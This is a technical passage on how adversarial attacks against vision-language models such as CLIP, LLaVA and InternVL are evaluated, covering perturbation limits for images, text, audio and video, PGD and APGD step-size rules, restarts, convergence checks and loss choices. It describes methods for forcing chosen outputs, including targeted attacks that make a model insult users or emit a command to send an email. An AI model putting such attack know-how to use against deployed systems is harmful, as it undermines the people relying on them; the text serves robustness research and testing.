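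Attacks limited to changing one word can still give the attacker very different choices. Lu and colleagues take ten candidates for the selected word, which makes ten sentences to try. Liu and colleagues try every synonym at every position, so a twelve-word caption with ten synonyms per word gives 120 sentences. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, replace one word with a trigger word chosen because it disturbs many sentences, whether or not it resembles the original word. They limit the attack to one word to keep it imperceptible, but a reader would probably notice an unrelated word in a caption.

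Ren and colleagues observe that earlier attacks limited how many words could be replaced but not what the new words could mean. They also compared the old and new words in four attacks and found average cosine similarities between 0.942 and 0.951, so the four seem about equally conspicuous. Even with such high similarity, the captions may be false, because antonyms appear in similar sentences and many language models give them similar vectors.

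The limit also applies to each caption separately. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the altered image is used to search a collection whose captions the attacker has also altered. The Flickr30K test set has 1,000 photographs with five captions each, so a limit of one word per caption can allow 5,000 replaced words. This setup fits an attacker who controls the whole database, but not a user who submits a single query.

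### Keeping the meaning

One alternative is to limit the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP's text encoder against one-character changes, most of which look like typing errors. On AG-News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, accuracy under such an attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%.

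But changing one character can also turn "boat" into "goat", while the harmless change from "sofa" to "couch" takes four. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adopted a rule from an earlier study that the attack may not create new English words. Without this rule, training against the strongest version of their attack lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the encoder learned to treat different words as the same. They apply the rule when testing retrieval and image generation but not classification, so an edit distance of one allows different attacks in different parts of the paper.

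Another option is to require a minimum similarity between the old and new text. Liu and colleagues accept only replacements whose vectors are close to the original word's, in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. For words missing from that space, they use BERT's suggestions without this safeguard against antonyms. Similarity thresholds have no natural value either, and the model that computes the score can be wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character-level attacks partly because Hou and colleagues (2023) had reported that 56.5% of their own word-level attacks changed the meaning.

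People can judge directly whether an altered text keeps its meaning. In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) attacked four models that answer questions about images, and asked five native English speakers to score 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from 0 to 1. The average score for meaning ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across the models, and an automatic similarity measure gave 0.52 to 0.66. The questions altered to fool LXMERT, one of the four models, had the highest automatic score and the lowest human score. Guan and colleagues conclude that people could hardly distinguish the altered questions from the originals, which is hard to reconcile with scores near the middle of the scale.

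A more useful check would be to show people the image with the altered question and ask them to answer it. If their answer differs from the original one, the attack has changed the task and shouldn't count. This is slow and has to be repeated for every new attack, but a random sample of the successes is enough for an estimate. If 40% of the sampled successes changed the right answer, an ASR of 50% falls to about 30%. Apart from sampling error, the corrected figure is a lower bound again.

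### Image only, text only, both

An attacker who may change both inputs can also choose to change only one, so with a perfect search the combined attack would succeed at least as often as either single attack. A higher ASR for a combined attack than for an image-only one is therefore not evidence that the method is better or the model weaker.

To separate the effects, an evaluator has to run three attacks on the same examples without changing either input's limit: image only, text only and both. Lu and colleagues report results that allow this comparison. They computed attacks on ALBEF, which merges image and text features in a further encoder, and tested them on ALBEF, the similar model TCL and two versions of CLIP. The table gives the ASR in percent when the model retrieves the caption of an image.

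| Attack | Input changed | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Image | 52.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| BERT-Attack | Text | 11.6 | 12.6 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| Sep-Attack | Both | 65.7 | 17.6 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 77.2 | 15.2 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| SGA | Both | 97.2 | 45.4 | 33.4 | 34.9 |

The first three rows form the design, with PGD changing only the image, BERT-Attack changing only the text, and Sep-Attack combining the two. On ALBEF, most of the combined effect comes from the image change. On CLIP, the image noise computed on ALBEF has little effect, and replacing one word accounts for nearly all of the combined result. SGA beats PGD by 24 points on the transformer version of CLIP, but it beats the text-only attack by just four. Someone who compared SGA only with PGD would credit the method with a gain that comes mostly from being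 allowed to change a word.

The first three rows also show whether the two changes reinforce each other. If they succeeded independently, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − ASR_image)(1 − ASR_text)

Assuming independence gives 58% on ALBEF and 36% on the transformer CLIP, while Sep-Attack reached 65.7% and 31.2%. This is a rough baseline, because some pairs are easy to break with either change. Still, the two attacks add more to each other on ALBEF, the model they were computed on, than on CLIP.

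Changes to two inputs can even cancel each other out. Zhang, Yi and Sang give an example in which a model must decide whether an image supports a sentence. The altered image alone makes it answer wrongly, but the attack fails when the sentence is independently altered too. In the table, Co-Attack does worse on both versions of CLIP than BERT-Attack alone, although its limits would have allowed the same altered captions with untouched images. Part of that gap may come from the implementation, since Ren and colleagues obtained 29.6% instead of 23.6% for Co-Attack on the transformer version at the same limits. In a white-box test, an evaluator can prevent such losses by running all three attacks and counting a pair as broken if any of them succeeds.

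Guan and colleagues also vary the limits, and their results show how much these affect which input appears weaker. In visual question answering, the image-only attack on LXMERT succeeded in 55.5% of cases at 8/255. The text-only attack succeeded in 48.7% with two replaced words and 59.5% with three. They conclude that models like LXMERT, which process image and text in separate branches before joining them, seem to rely more on the text. For LXMERT, the text attack succeeded more often than the image attack with three replaced words but not with two. In a test of spatial reasoning, changing three words succeeded against LXMERT in 59.7% of cases, while changing three words and the image succeeded in only 54.0%, so the combined search must have missed attacks that the text-only search found.

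Testing image and text attacks separately shows which input a model's defence protects. Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined ordinary and robust encoders in CLIP, then attacked images with a budget of 2/255 and texts with a one-character change. Only the models with two robust encoders resisted both attacks. A robust image encoder such as FARE does not protect the text input.

### Sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, so PGD works on sound much as it does on images. The numbers, called samples, describe the sound wave and usually range from −1 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 lets the attacker change each sample by up to 0.01. Loud speech can hide a change of this size, but in a pause it may be clearly audible as hiss.

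The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes loudness into account. For a recording x and an added change δ, it is

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ xₜ² / Σ δₜ²) decibels

and a higher value means quieter noise. At 20 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the signal's typical amplitude. If the attacker moves every sample by 0.01, the SNR is 20 decibels for a recording with a typical amplitude of 0.1 and only 6 for one of 0.02. An ℓ∞ limit and an SNR limit are therefore comparable only if the evaluator also reports how loud the recordings are.

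SNR averages over the whole clip, so an attacker can concentrate the noise in one moment. In a ten-second recording with an SNR of 30 decibels, all the noise could fall within a tenth of a second. During that time it would be only 10 decibels below the recording's average level, and easy to hear if nobody is speaking.

Limits based on psychoacoustic masking come closest to what a listener notices. A loud sound hides quieter sounds of similar pitch that occur at nearly the same time. A model of human hearing estimates how loud an added sound can be before people hear it, for each short stretch of the recording and each frequency band, and the attack has to stay below this threshold. The threshold depends on the hearing model, and different loudspeakers or volumes can make hidden noise audible. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that people can't hear, so compression may remove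 part of the attack. A test of attacks on audio files should include whatever compression the files would undergo.

### Video

For video, evaluators must also decide how many frames the attacker may change. This limit works like an ℓ0 norm over time, with a pixel budget for each altered frame. Because many models process only a sample of the frames, the limit should specify whether it counts frames in the full video or only those the model processes. Three altered frames out of 300 may all be missed by the sampling, but altering three of the eight frames the model processes could determine its answer.

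In the driving study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues instead add the same noise to every frame of a sequence. For Dolphins, a driving model that takes video, they limit the computation by deriving this noise from six frames, chosen so that the model's attention differs as much as possible between them. Repeating the noise restricts the attacker, who could otherwise choose new noise for each of 100 frames and have 100 times as many values to set at the same ε. Repeated noise may also be harder to see, because a fixed pattern can look like dirt on the lens while changing noise flickers. Two video attacks with equal pixel budgets are therefore comparable only if both repeat the noise or both vary it.

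### Is there a common scale?

A common scale would convert one replaced word into a number of brightness levels. The results of Ren and colleagues allow a rough conversion for their own attack, again computed on ALBEF. Against the transformer CLIP, the attack succeeded in 52.5% of cases with one word and 2/255. A second word raised this to 69.3%, which lies between the results for one word at 8/255 (63.3%) and at 16/255 (72.2%). Against TCL, two words at 2/255 gave 80.4%, between the one-word results at 4/255 (74.2%) and 8/255 (82.8%). The second word was equivalent to about twice as many brightness levels on CLIP as on TCL, so a conversion based on attack success would have to change with the model under test.

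Limits could also be based on the distance between embedding vectors. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) divides the change in a search ranking by how far the edit moves the text's vector. The worst scores came from trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation or capital letters. This measure covers only text, but CLIP puts images in the same vector space, so an evaluator could in principle allow any change to either input that moves its vector by less than a set distance. However, defences such as FARE train the encoder to keep its vectors still under attack, so the same distance would permit much larger changes to the input of a defended model than to that of an undefended one. A separate encoder could measure the distance for both models, though the attacker might find changes that fool this encoder too.

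In practice, researchers state a separate limit for each input. Even Delattre and colleagues, who certify robustness for both inputs jointly, state their guarantee as an ℓ2 distance for the image and a number of tokens for the text. Two combined attacks are comparable if both limits and the rules for replacing words match. If one attack allows more noise and the other allows more word replacements, neither has the larger budget overall.

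## How do step size and number of iterations change the result?

The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attack may change each pixel value, and the step size α and number of iterations N determine how much of that budget it can use. Each PGD iteration changes a pixel value by at most α, so N iterations starting from the clean image change it by at most Nα. If Nα is smaller than ε, the attack can't use the whole budget.

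### How far can a pixel value move?

Lu and colleagues attacked retrieval models with ten steps of 0.5/255, which can change each pixel by at most 5/255. That is ample for their budget of 2/255. If another evaluator copies these settings but raises the budget to 8/255, the attack still stops at 5/255, so the score reported for 8/255 describes a smaller change. It is still an upper bound on the true robust score, but a needlessly loose one, and the software gives no warning. The evaluator can catch the error by measuring the largest pixel change in the attacked images. Another sign is a score that stays the same as the budget rises, because when the attack starts from the clean image, these settings produce exactly the same images at 5/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

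Many attacks start from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image. A value may then start at −ε when the gradient points up, so it must move 2ε to reach the other limit. With ten steps of 0.5/255 at ε = 8/255, only 5 in 16 values can reach the limit in the gradient's direction, even if the gradient never changes sign. Values end an average of 4.2 levels from the original in that direction, compared with 5 from a clean start, so the random start makes this weak attack slightly weaker.

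Units matter for α as much as for ε. If the code enforces ε on the original pixel values but takes steps of 1/255 on CLIP's normalised values, each step changes the original by only about 0.27 levels, and ten steps fall short of a budget of 4/255. Zhang, Yi and Sang give their step size as 1.25, without a unit. If they mean brightness levels, ten steps can cover 12.5 levels. If they mean a multiple of ε/N, ten steps can cover 2.5 levels, which is enough for their budget of 2/255 from the clean image but not from every random start.

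Patch attacks need a much longer reach (step size times number of iterations) because they may change a pixel value by the full 255 levels. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran theirs for 100 iterations with α = 8/255, a reach of 800 levels. Ten iterations at that step size would have covered only 80 levels, less than a third of the range.

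### Rules for the step size

Madry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with α = 2/255 at ε = 8/255, or α = ε/4. In the driving study, Zhang and colleagues used α = 2ε/N, which at ε = 0.1 and N = 50 made each step 0.004, or about one brightness level. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on images attacked with ten steps of 1/255 for both the 2/255 and the 4/255 budget. The table gives the reach of such rules as a multiple of ε. To be able to reach any point within the budget, an attack needs a reach of at least 1 from a clean start and at least 2 from a random start.

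| Rule for α | 10 steps, ε = 2/255 | 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 100 steps, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 1/255 | 5 | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| ε/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 2ε/N | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A fixed step size is safe only near its intended budget. A step of α = 1/255 does have one practical advantage. If the attack starts from an image's whole brightness levels, every value stays on a whole level, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file involves no rounding.

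With α = ε/4, the total distance a value can move grows with both ε and N, but more iterations don't make the steps finer. From a clean start, each value can take only nine positions: the original, four above it and four below. With α = 2ε/N, the steps get finer as N grows, but the total distance is always 2ε, just enough to go from one limit of the budget to the other. If the gradient first sends a value to the wrong limit and then reverses, the remaining steps only bring it back to where it started, however large N is.

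### When steps are too large

If the step size α is at least twice the budget ε, each step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one of its two limits, and the value jumps to the other limit whenever its gradient changes sign. The attack then tests only the corners of the permitted set. This can be enough for an undefended classifier, but the attack can't find an adversarial image that needs some values between the limits.

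Smaller fixed steps run into a milder form of the same problem. Ignoring the limits for a moment, the effect of one signed step on the loss is roughly

L(x + αs) ≈ L(x) + α · Σⱼ|gⱼ| − ½α²c

where gⱼ is the gradient for pixel value j, s holds the signs of these gradients, and c measures how sharply the loss bends downwards in the direction s. If c is positive, the step raises the loss only if α is below 2Σⱼ|gⱼ|/c. Near a peak the gradients shrink, and so does the largest useful step. Plain gradient ascent slows down there by itself, since its steps are proportional to the gradient. A signed step keeps its full length, so PGD jumps back and forth across the peak.

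*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted attack on InternVL-2.5, an open generative VLM. The attack looks for one altered image that makes the model give a chosen answer to many different questions, partly by increasing the attention the language model pays to the image. The paper plots the loss for five images under fixed-step PGD and under a version with momentum. With both methods, the loss fell at first but began to swing up and down after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack switched between success and failure as it did.

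If an evaluator tests only the last image of such a run, the result depends on where the run stopped. Keeping the best image found so far avoids this. The evaluator can find that image without generating a full answer at every step, which would be slow, because a targeted attack already computes the probability of each target token given the ones before it. If every target token is the most probable choice at its position, a model that always picks the most probable token will produce the target text, apart from small numerical differences.

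Wang and colleagues avoid most of the swings by shrinking the step size during the attack. They begin with α = 1/255 (2/255 for Qwen2.5-VL) and divide it by ten every 100 steps, for 300 steps in all. When they removed this schedule from their attack at ε = 16/255, success fell from 100% to 90% on the question used in the attack and from 99.6% to 74.7% on unrelated questions. Ordinary PGD reached 80% on the original question and 1.2% on unrelated ones. The schedule therefore accounts for about half of the new attack's lead over PGD on the original question and about a quarter on unrelated questions.

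### Auto-PGD step by step

Croce and Hein (2020) designed APGD so that the evaluator has to choose only the number of iterations. Each iteration computes an ordinary signed step and then adds part of the previous movement, which is called momentum:

z = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ)) ]

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + 0.75 · (z − xᵢ) + 0.25 · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) ]

APGD's momentum term dampens sudden reversals in update direction. APGD also stores the image with the highest loss so far.

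At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve α. The checkpoints come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The previous checkpoint left α unchanged, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size α, APGD continues from the best image it has found so far. It returns the best image from the whole run, which may not be the last one.

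Croce and Hein start APGD with a step size of α = 2ε. In plain PGD, this step would move values from one limit to the other, but APGD's momentum shortens the move. A value resting at +ε whose gradient turns negative moves to −0.5ε. Schlarmann and colleagues start with α = ε, which the original version can't reach until the first checkpoint, at iteration 22 in a run of 100. The starting step sizes differ by only one halving, so the choice should matter most in short runs. Still, "APGD with 100 iterations" doesn't fully describe the attack because it omits the initial step size.

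Because the checkpoints are set as percentages of the total number of iterations, N, a short run can use different step sizes from the start of a long one. A run of 500 iterations can halve its step after 110 iterations, while a run of 10,000 keeps its initial step for at least 2,200. To find out what 500 iterations would have achieved, an evaluator has to run the attack again with N = 500.

### Adam

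Some evaluators replace the signed step with Adam, a method that developers commonly use to train neural networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. Apart from small corrections, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← Π[ x + α · m/√v ]

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is close to +1 or −1 and the value moves by α, as in PGD. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m falls towards zero while v does not, so the steps for that value get shorter. Adam thus reduces the swings separately for each pixel value.

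The evaluator still has to choose α, called the learning rate in Adam. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tried five rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and found 0.001 best on all three of their models. If the attack updates pixel values directly, this rate is between a fifth and a half of their budgets of 0.002 to 0.005, which is not far from the old rule of ε/4. The largest rate they tried would then be at least 2ε for all of these budgets, large enough to move a pixel value from one limit to the other in a single step.

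Xiaosen Wang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed-step PGD with their own attack, VMA, which uses Adam. They credit Adam with VMA's stability. The table gives the share of attempts at ε = 16/255 in which the model answered the question used in the attack with exactly the target text. The images come from VQAv2 and from harmless examples in VLGuard, a safety dataset.

| Model and images | PGD | VMA (Adam) | Attention Hijacking |
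|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | 69.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 66.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VLGuard | 26.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VQAv2 | 38.0% | 31.0% | 92.0% |
| InternVL-2.5, VLGuard | 92.8% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| InternVL-2.5, VQAv2 | 92.0% | 44.6% | 96.8% |

Testing Qwen2.5-VL only with PGD would overstate its robustness to changes of 16 brightness levels, which it usually resists under PGD but not under the other attacks. Adam isn't a reliable replacement, because on the VQAv2 images VMA did 47 points worse than PGD against InternVL-2.5. That gap is larger than the error ranges, which are up to 29 points either way.

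The PGD result for LLaVA-1.5 is also hard to reconcile with the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, whose attack succeeded in every attempt at only 4/255. They counted any output that contained the target text as a success, while Wang and colleagues required an exact match. But VMA met the stricter criterion in 98.8% of attempts on the same images as PGD, so most of PGD's failures come from its search rather than the stricter criterion.

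### Random starts and restarts

A random start can move the search away from a point where the gradient is useless, and it lets the evaluator repeat the attack and get a different result.

Some attacks can't begin at the clean image at all. Attacks on an encoder often push the vector φ(z) of the altered image away from the vector φ(x) of the clean one. If the loss is the squared distance between them, its gradient is

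∇L = 2Jᵀ(φ(z) − φ(x))

where J describes how the vector responds to each pixel value. At z = x the difference is zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. The same happens when the loss is the cosine similarity, which is at its maximum there. A tiny amount of noise solves the problem. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, whose attack pushes internal representations away from their clean values, begin with random noise close to zero. Wang and colleagues also start with very small noise. Neither start covers the budget in the way that uniform noise between −ε and +ε does, so "random start" can mean quite different things.

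With restarts, the evaluator runs the attack several times from different random points and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run has a chance p of success on a given image, R independent runs succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

If each run independently has a 20% chance of breaking an image, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. This calculation applies to one image at a time, and using an average success rate across images can badly overstate the benefit of more runs. Suppose one run of an attack breaks 7 of 25 images. If every image had the same 28% chance of breaking, twenty runs would break nearly all of them. But twenty runs would still break only seven if the same seven images always break and the other eighteen never do.

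Instead of restarting, an attack can spend the same iterations on one longer run. Restarts help when the search gets stuck at local maxima that depend on the starting point, while a longer run helps when the search is still making progress when it stops. In their untargeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues take a third approach and start the last stage from the altered image that gave the lowest score in the earlier stages. This builds on earlier progress but keeps the search close to where it was. Studies should report the number of runs, because ten restarts of 100 iterations each take ten times as much computation as a single run of 100.

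### How many iterations are enough?

Schlarmann and colleagues tested how the number of iterations affects targeted attacks on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. At ε = 2/255, APGD produced the target text in 59.3% of attempts with 500 iterations and in 100% with 10,000. At ε = 4/255, 500 iterations were enough for 100% success.

If the researchers had stopped at 500 iterations, an undefended model would have appeared to resist about 40% of attacks at the smaller budget, although its true robustness on those images was zero. The larger budget probably needs fewer iterations because it contains more images that produce the target text, which makes one easier to find. A researcher who chose N by testing at 4/255 and then used it at 2/255 would overestimate the model's robustness in the same way.

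Success also depended on the target text. After 500 iterations at 2/255, the attack had succeeded on all 25 images when the target was an insult to the user and a refusal to answer, but on only 7 when it was a command to send an email. Testing the insult alone would have suggested that 500 iterations were enough. Using lists of 20 to 100 random words as targets, Wang and colleagues also found that success fell as the target got longer. Longer texts may be harder to force however many iterations are run, or they may need more iterations than the attack allowed.

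For classification and similar tasks, the first few iterations often cause most of the drop in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attacked several models at ε = 2/255 with FGA, a method that pushes the image's features away from those of the correct label or text. BEiT-3, like ALBEF, merges image and text features. The table gives accuracy, which for retrieval means the share of images whose first retrieved caption is correct.

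| Task and model | No attack | 1 iteration | 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, CLIP | 62.3% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 classification, CLIP | 89.2% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Caption retrieval on Flickr30K, CLIP | 81.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Judging statements about two images, BEiT-3 | 83.5% | 27.6% | 0.9% |
| Does the image support the text?, ALBEF | 79.9% | 39.1% | 5.7% |
| Questions about images (VQAv2), ALBEF | 75.8% | 60.7% | 48.7% |

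One iteration reduced accuracy by 55% to 91% as much as ten did. A one-iteration test would still overstate the models' robustness, because accuracies of 30% or 40% suggest partial robustness where there is almost none. On VQAv2, the model still answered 48.7% of the questions correctly after ten iterations. That was 12 points lower than after one iteration, so 48.7% may not be the lowest score this attack can reach.

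Zheng and colleagues also varied the budget and the number of iterations for BEiT-3 on Flickr30K. They call the number of iterations "step", which is easy to mistake for the step size. The attack became stronger as the budget ε grew with one iteration, and as the number of iterations increased with the budget fixed at 0.5, presumably half a brightness level. Both effects levelled off. Because the budget was varied only at one iteration, and the iterations only at one small budget, the results don't show how many iterations the attack needs at each budget. Finding that out would require testing every budget at every iteration count.

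### How to show that an attack has converged

An attack has converged when running more iterations no longer changes the result. The usual evidence is a plot of the loss against the number of iterations, but it is best to plot the success rate as well, because the loss can change while the success rate doesn't. In an untargeted attack, the loss can keep rising long after the answer is wrong. In a targeted attack, the loss can fall steadily while a single word that stays wrong keeps the target text from appearing.

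If a model always chooses the most probable token, a targeted attack is certain to have succeeded once the loss, summed as −log P over the target tokens, is below log 2 (about 0.69). Every target token then has a probability above one half, so no other token can be more probable. The attack may also succeed at a higher loss. Many programs report the average loss per token instead of the sum, in which case the limit is 0.69 divided by the number of target tokens.

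Images on which the attack succeeded early can dominate the average loss, so it is more useful to plot the loss for only the images on which the attack has not yet succeeded. If that loss is still moving in the attacker's favour at the last iteration, the run was too short.

A flat curve is weaker evidence that the attack has found the best image in the budget when the step size shrinks. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.01/255 for the last 100 steps, so these steps together can change a pixel value by at most one brightness level. The curve has to flatten at the end, even if a better image exists elsewhere in the budget. The same is true of APGD with many halvings and of α = 2ε/N with a large N.

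The better test is to double the number of iterations, N, and rerun the whole attack on the same images, with the step-size schedule stretched to match. The evaluator counts an image as broken if either run breaks it. If 200 of 500 images survive the run with 100 iterations and 170 of those also survive the run with 200, robust accuracy has fallen from 40% to 34% and the evaluator should double N again. If only one or two more images break, further doubling will probably add little.

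Doubling the number of iterations to check for convergence isn't foolproof. In the targeted test on LLaVA, 500 iterations gave 59.3% success, but complete success took 10,000, twenty times as many. An attack can also make no progress over one doubling and then succeed after several more, so it is sensible to occasionally run ten times as many iterations on a few images that survived the attack. More iterations won't help if an attack converges on a poor result because of an unsuitable objective or misleading gradients.

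### What does an iteration cost?

Two attacks with the same number of iterations can need very different amounts of computing time. On one H800 processor, Wang and colleagues found that an iteration of their attack without extra questions took 1.12 times as long as one of PGD. The full version, which optimises the image for several wordings of the question at once, took 3.53 times as long per iteration and used 1.42 times the memory. Its 300 iterations therefore take as long as about 1,060 iterations of PGD.

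This extra computation doesn't explain the new attack's success on unrelated questions. When Wang and colleagues gave PGD additional wordings too, its success on these questions rose only from 1.2% to 12.2%, while their attack reached 96.0% even without the additional wordings. Extra computation could matter more in other comparisons. For example, the transfer version of FGA sums the loss over four resized copies of the image, so each iteration requires at least four passes through the encoder.

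Numerical precision also affects how long an attack takes. Schlarmann and colleagues run most of their untargeted attack with 16-bit numbers, which is faster than using the usual 32 bits but makes the attack weaker, partly because very small gradients can round to zero and leave the affected pixels unchanged. They use the 32-bit attack only on images that still score well. On COCO, they stop attacking an image once its CIDEr score is below 10.

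On 200 images per dataset with OpenFlamingo, this approach took 40 minutes on average, compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes for an earlier attack that used 32-bit precision throughout. It was also stronger, reducing the COCO score of the model with FARE at ε = 4/255 to 21.7, while the earlier attack left it at 55.6. The faster attack also tries several reference captions for each image, so the lower score doesn't come from the savings alone. Still, the comparison shows that hours of computation are a poor measure of how thorough a test was.

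A useful account of an attack's compute gives the number of forward and backward passes per image, including restarts and copies, along with the precision, hardware and total time. It should also include the compute used for tuning. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues gave each of their seven attacks 1,000 gradient steps, but this count leaves out the search for the best layers to target in their own attack, in which they tested every layer separately on a small validation set.

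### Equal effort or convergence?

Giving every attack the same amount of computation makes a comparison fairer, because otherwise a new method might win only because it ran for longer. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran every attack for 1,000 steps for this reason, and to leave enough computing time for 100 images per setting. However, one attack may lead after 100 steps and another after 5,000, so a curve of success against computing time is more informative than the result at a single stopping point. A shared learning rate is also fair only if it suits every attack.

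This argument doesn't apply to evaluating a model's robustness. Stopping an attack early doesn't make a model more robust, and using the same number of iterations on two models doesn't make their scores equally close to their true values. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore argue that measuring actual robustness requires a strong attack, and they used 10,000 iterations for their targeted tests. Running that many iterations limited them to a small sample. With 150 attempts per encoder and budget, five encoders and two budgets, the experiment needed up to 15 million iterations. Testing 500 images per target text in the same way would have taken up to 300 million.

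Real attackers also have limited computing time, so an attack run to convergence may be stronger than any they could carry out. A threat model can therefore include a limit on computing time, but the limit should reflect how long an attacker could spend on one image. An attacker often needs only one image to work, while an evaluator has to attack hundreds. The 40-minute evaluation spent about 12 seconds on each image. Someone who cared about a single image could spend an hour on it, 300 times as long, at very little expense.

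Evaluators who can't run every attack to convergence can estimate how much further robust accuracy would fall by running a longer attack on a random sample of the surviving images. Suppose 200 of 500 images survive 100 iterations, for a robust accuracy of 40%. The evaluator attacks 50 randomly chosen survivors with 5,000 iterations each, and 10 of them break. This suggests that the longer attack would break about 40 of the 200, lowering robust accuracy to roughly 32%. Testing the sample takes 250,000 iterations, compared with a million for all the survivors.

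## Which objective and which mix of attacks should be used?

An attack follows the gradient of a loss, but evaluators report accuracy or CIDEr. Neither has a usable gradient, because accuracy jumps between right and wrong and CIDEr is computed from words the model has already chosen. The attacker therefore has to maximize a different loss, one that is usually high when the answer is wrong. If that loss doesn't track wrong answers well, it can rise while the answer stays right.

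### Losses for CLIP classification

The usual loss for CLIP is cross-entropy. Write fₖ for the cosine between the image vector and the prompt of class k, y for the right class and s for a fixed multiplier, which is 100 in the released CLIP models. Then

pₖ = exp(s·fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s·fⱼ)

L = −log p_y

∇L = s · Σₖ≠y pₖ (∇fₖ − ∇f_y)

Each wrong class pushes towards its own prompt and away from the right one, weighted by its probability pₖ. When the model is very sure of the right class, all these weights are nearly zero. If the right prompt leads every other by 0.2, no wrong class has a weight above e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless it gets rounded to zero. Half-precision (16-bit) numbers can't represent positive values below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an attack that computes these weights at half precision may never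 change the input.

The multiplier s also changes the direction of the attack. In the formula that Schlarmann and colleagues give for TeCoA's training loss, s is 1. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, every class then has a weight of about 0.001, and the attack moves the image toward the average of the 999 wrong prompts instead of the nearest one. Multiplying all the cosines by 100 doesn't change any prediction, so the same classifier can get different robust scores from two cross-entropy attacks that differ only in s.

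Croce and Hein (2020) designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence on scale:

DLR = −(f_y − maxₖ≠y fₖ) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the right class scores 0.30 and the next two score 0.25 and 0.20, the loss is −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if all three are multiplied by 100. It becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead.

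The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen one and slightly changes the denominator. The evaluator runs it against several wrong classes in turn, because the one that scores highest at the start may not be the easiest to reach. Schlarmann and colleagues use the targeted version and note that Mao and colleagues had tested TeCoA with the weaker untargeted one.

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four. Schlarmann and colleagues could therefore run only the cross-entropy attack on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% under attack at 4/255. A model that gives every image the same answer would also score about 50%, and no attack could lower its score. The 50.2% still counts towards their average robustness over 13 datasets, where FARE leads TeCoA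 by 32.4% to 31.9%. Without PCAM, the lead shrinks to less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Losses for generated text

White-box attacks on generative VLMs usually raise −log P summed over the tokens of a reference answer. This loss can rise without the output becoming wrong, because the reference is only one of many right answers. For example, an attack can make "A dog runs on a beach" very improbable by making "A puppy plays in the sand" more probable, which leaves the caption correct.

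The sum also has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of one token from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the loss as much as lowering another from 0.9 to 0.0009, but only the second change is likely to alter the output. The loss at each position is also computed with the correct earlier words as input, whereas a model generating freely continues from its own words. A high loss late in the caption may therefore come from a sentence that the model would never have begun.

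Short answers have a similar problem, because lowering the probability of "sofa" may only lead the model to answer "couch", which can also count as correct. A targeted attack avoids this by raising the probability of one word that is wrong for nearly every question.

The reference also makes the attack specific to one task. Mei and colleagues computed images with a white-box captioning attack at ε = 4/255 and tested them on question answering, then did the reverse. In both cases, the images did little damage on the other task. A low captioning score under attack therefore doesn't mean that the same images would spoil the model's answers to questions, so each task needs its own attack.

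### Distance between image features

An attack that only pushes the image encoder's output away from its value for the clean image needs no reference answer, so the same altered image can be used for every task. Mei and colleagues report that their encoder attack takes about an eighth as long as a full white-box attack.

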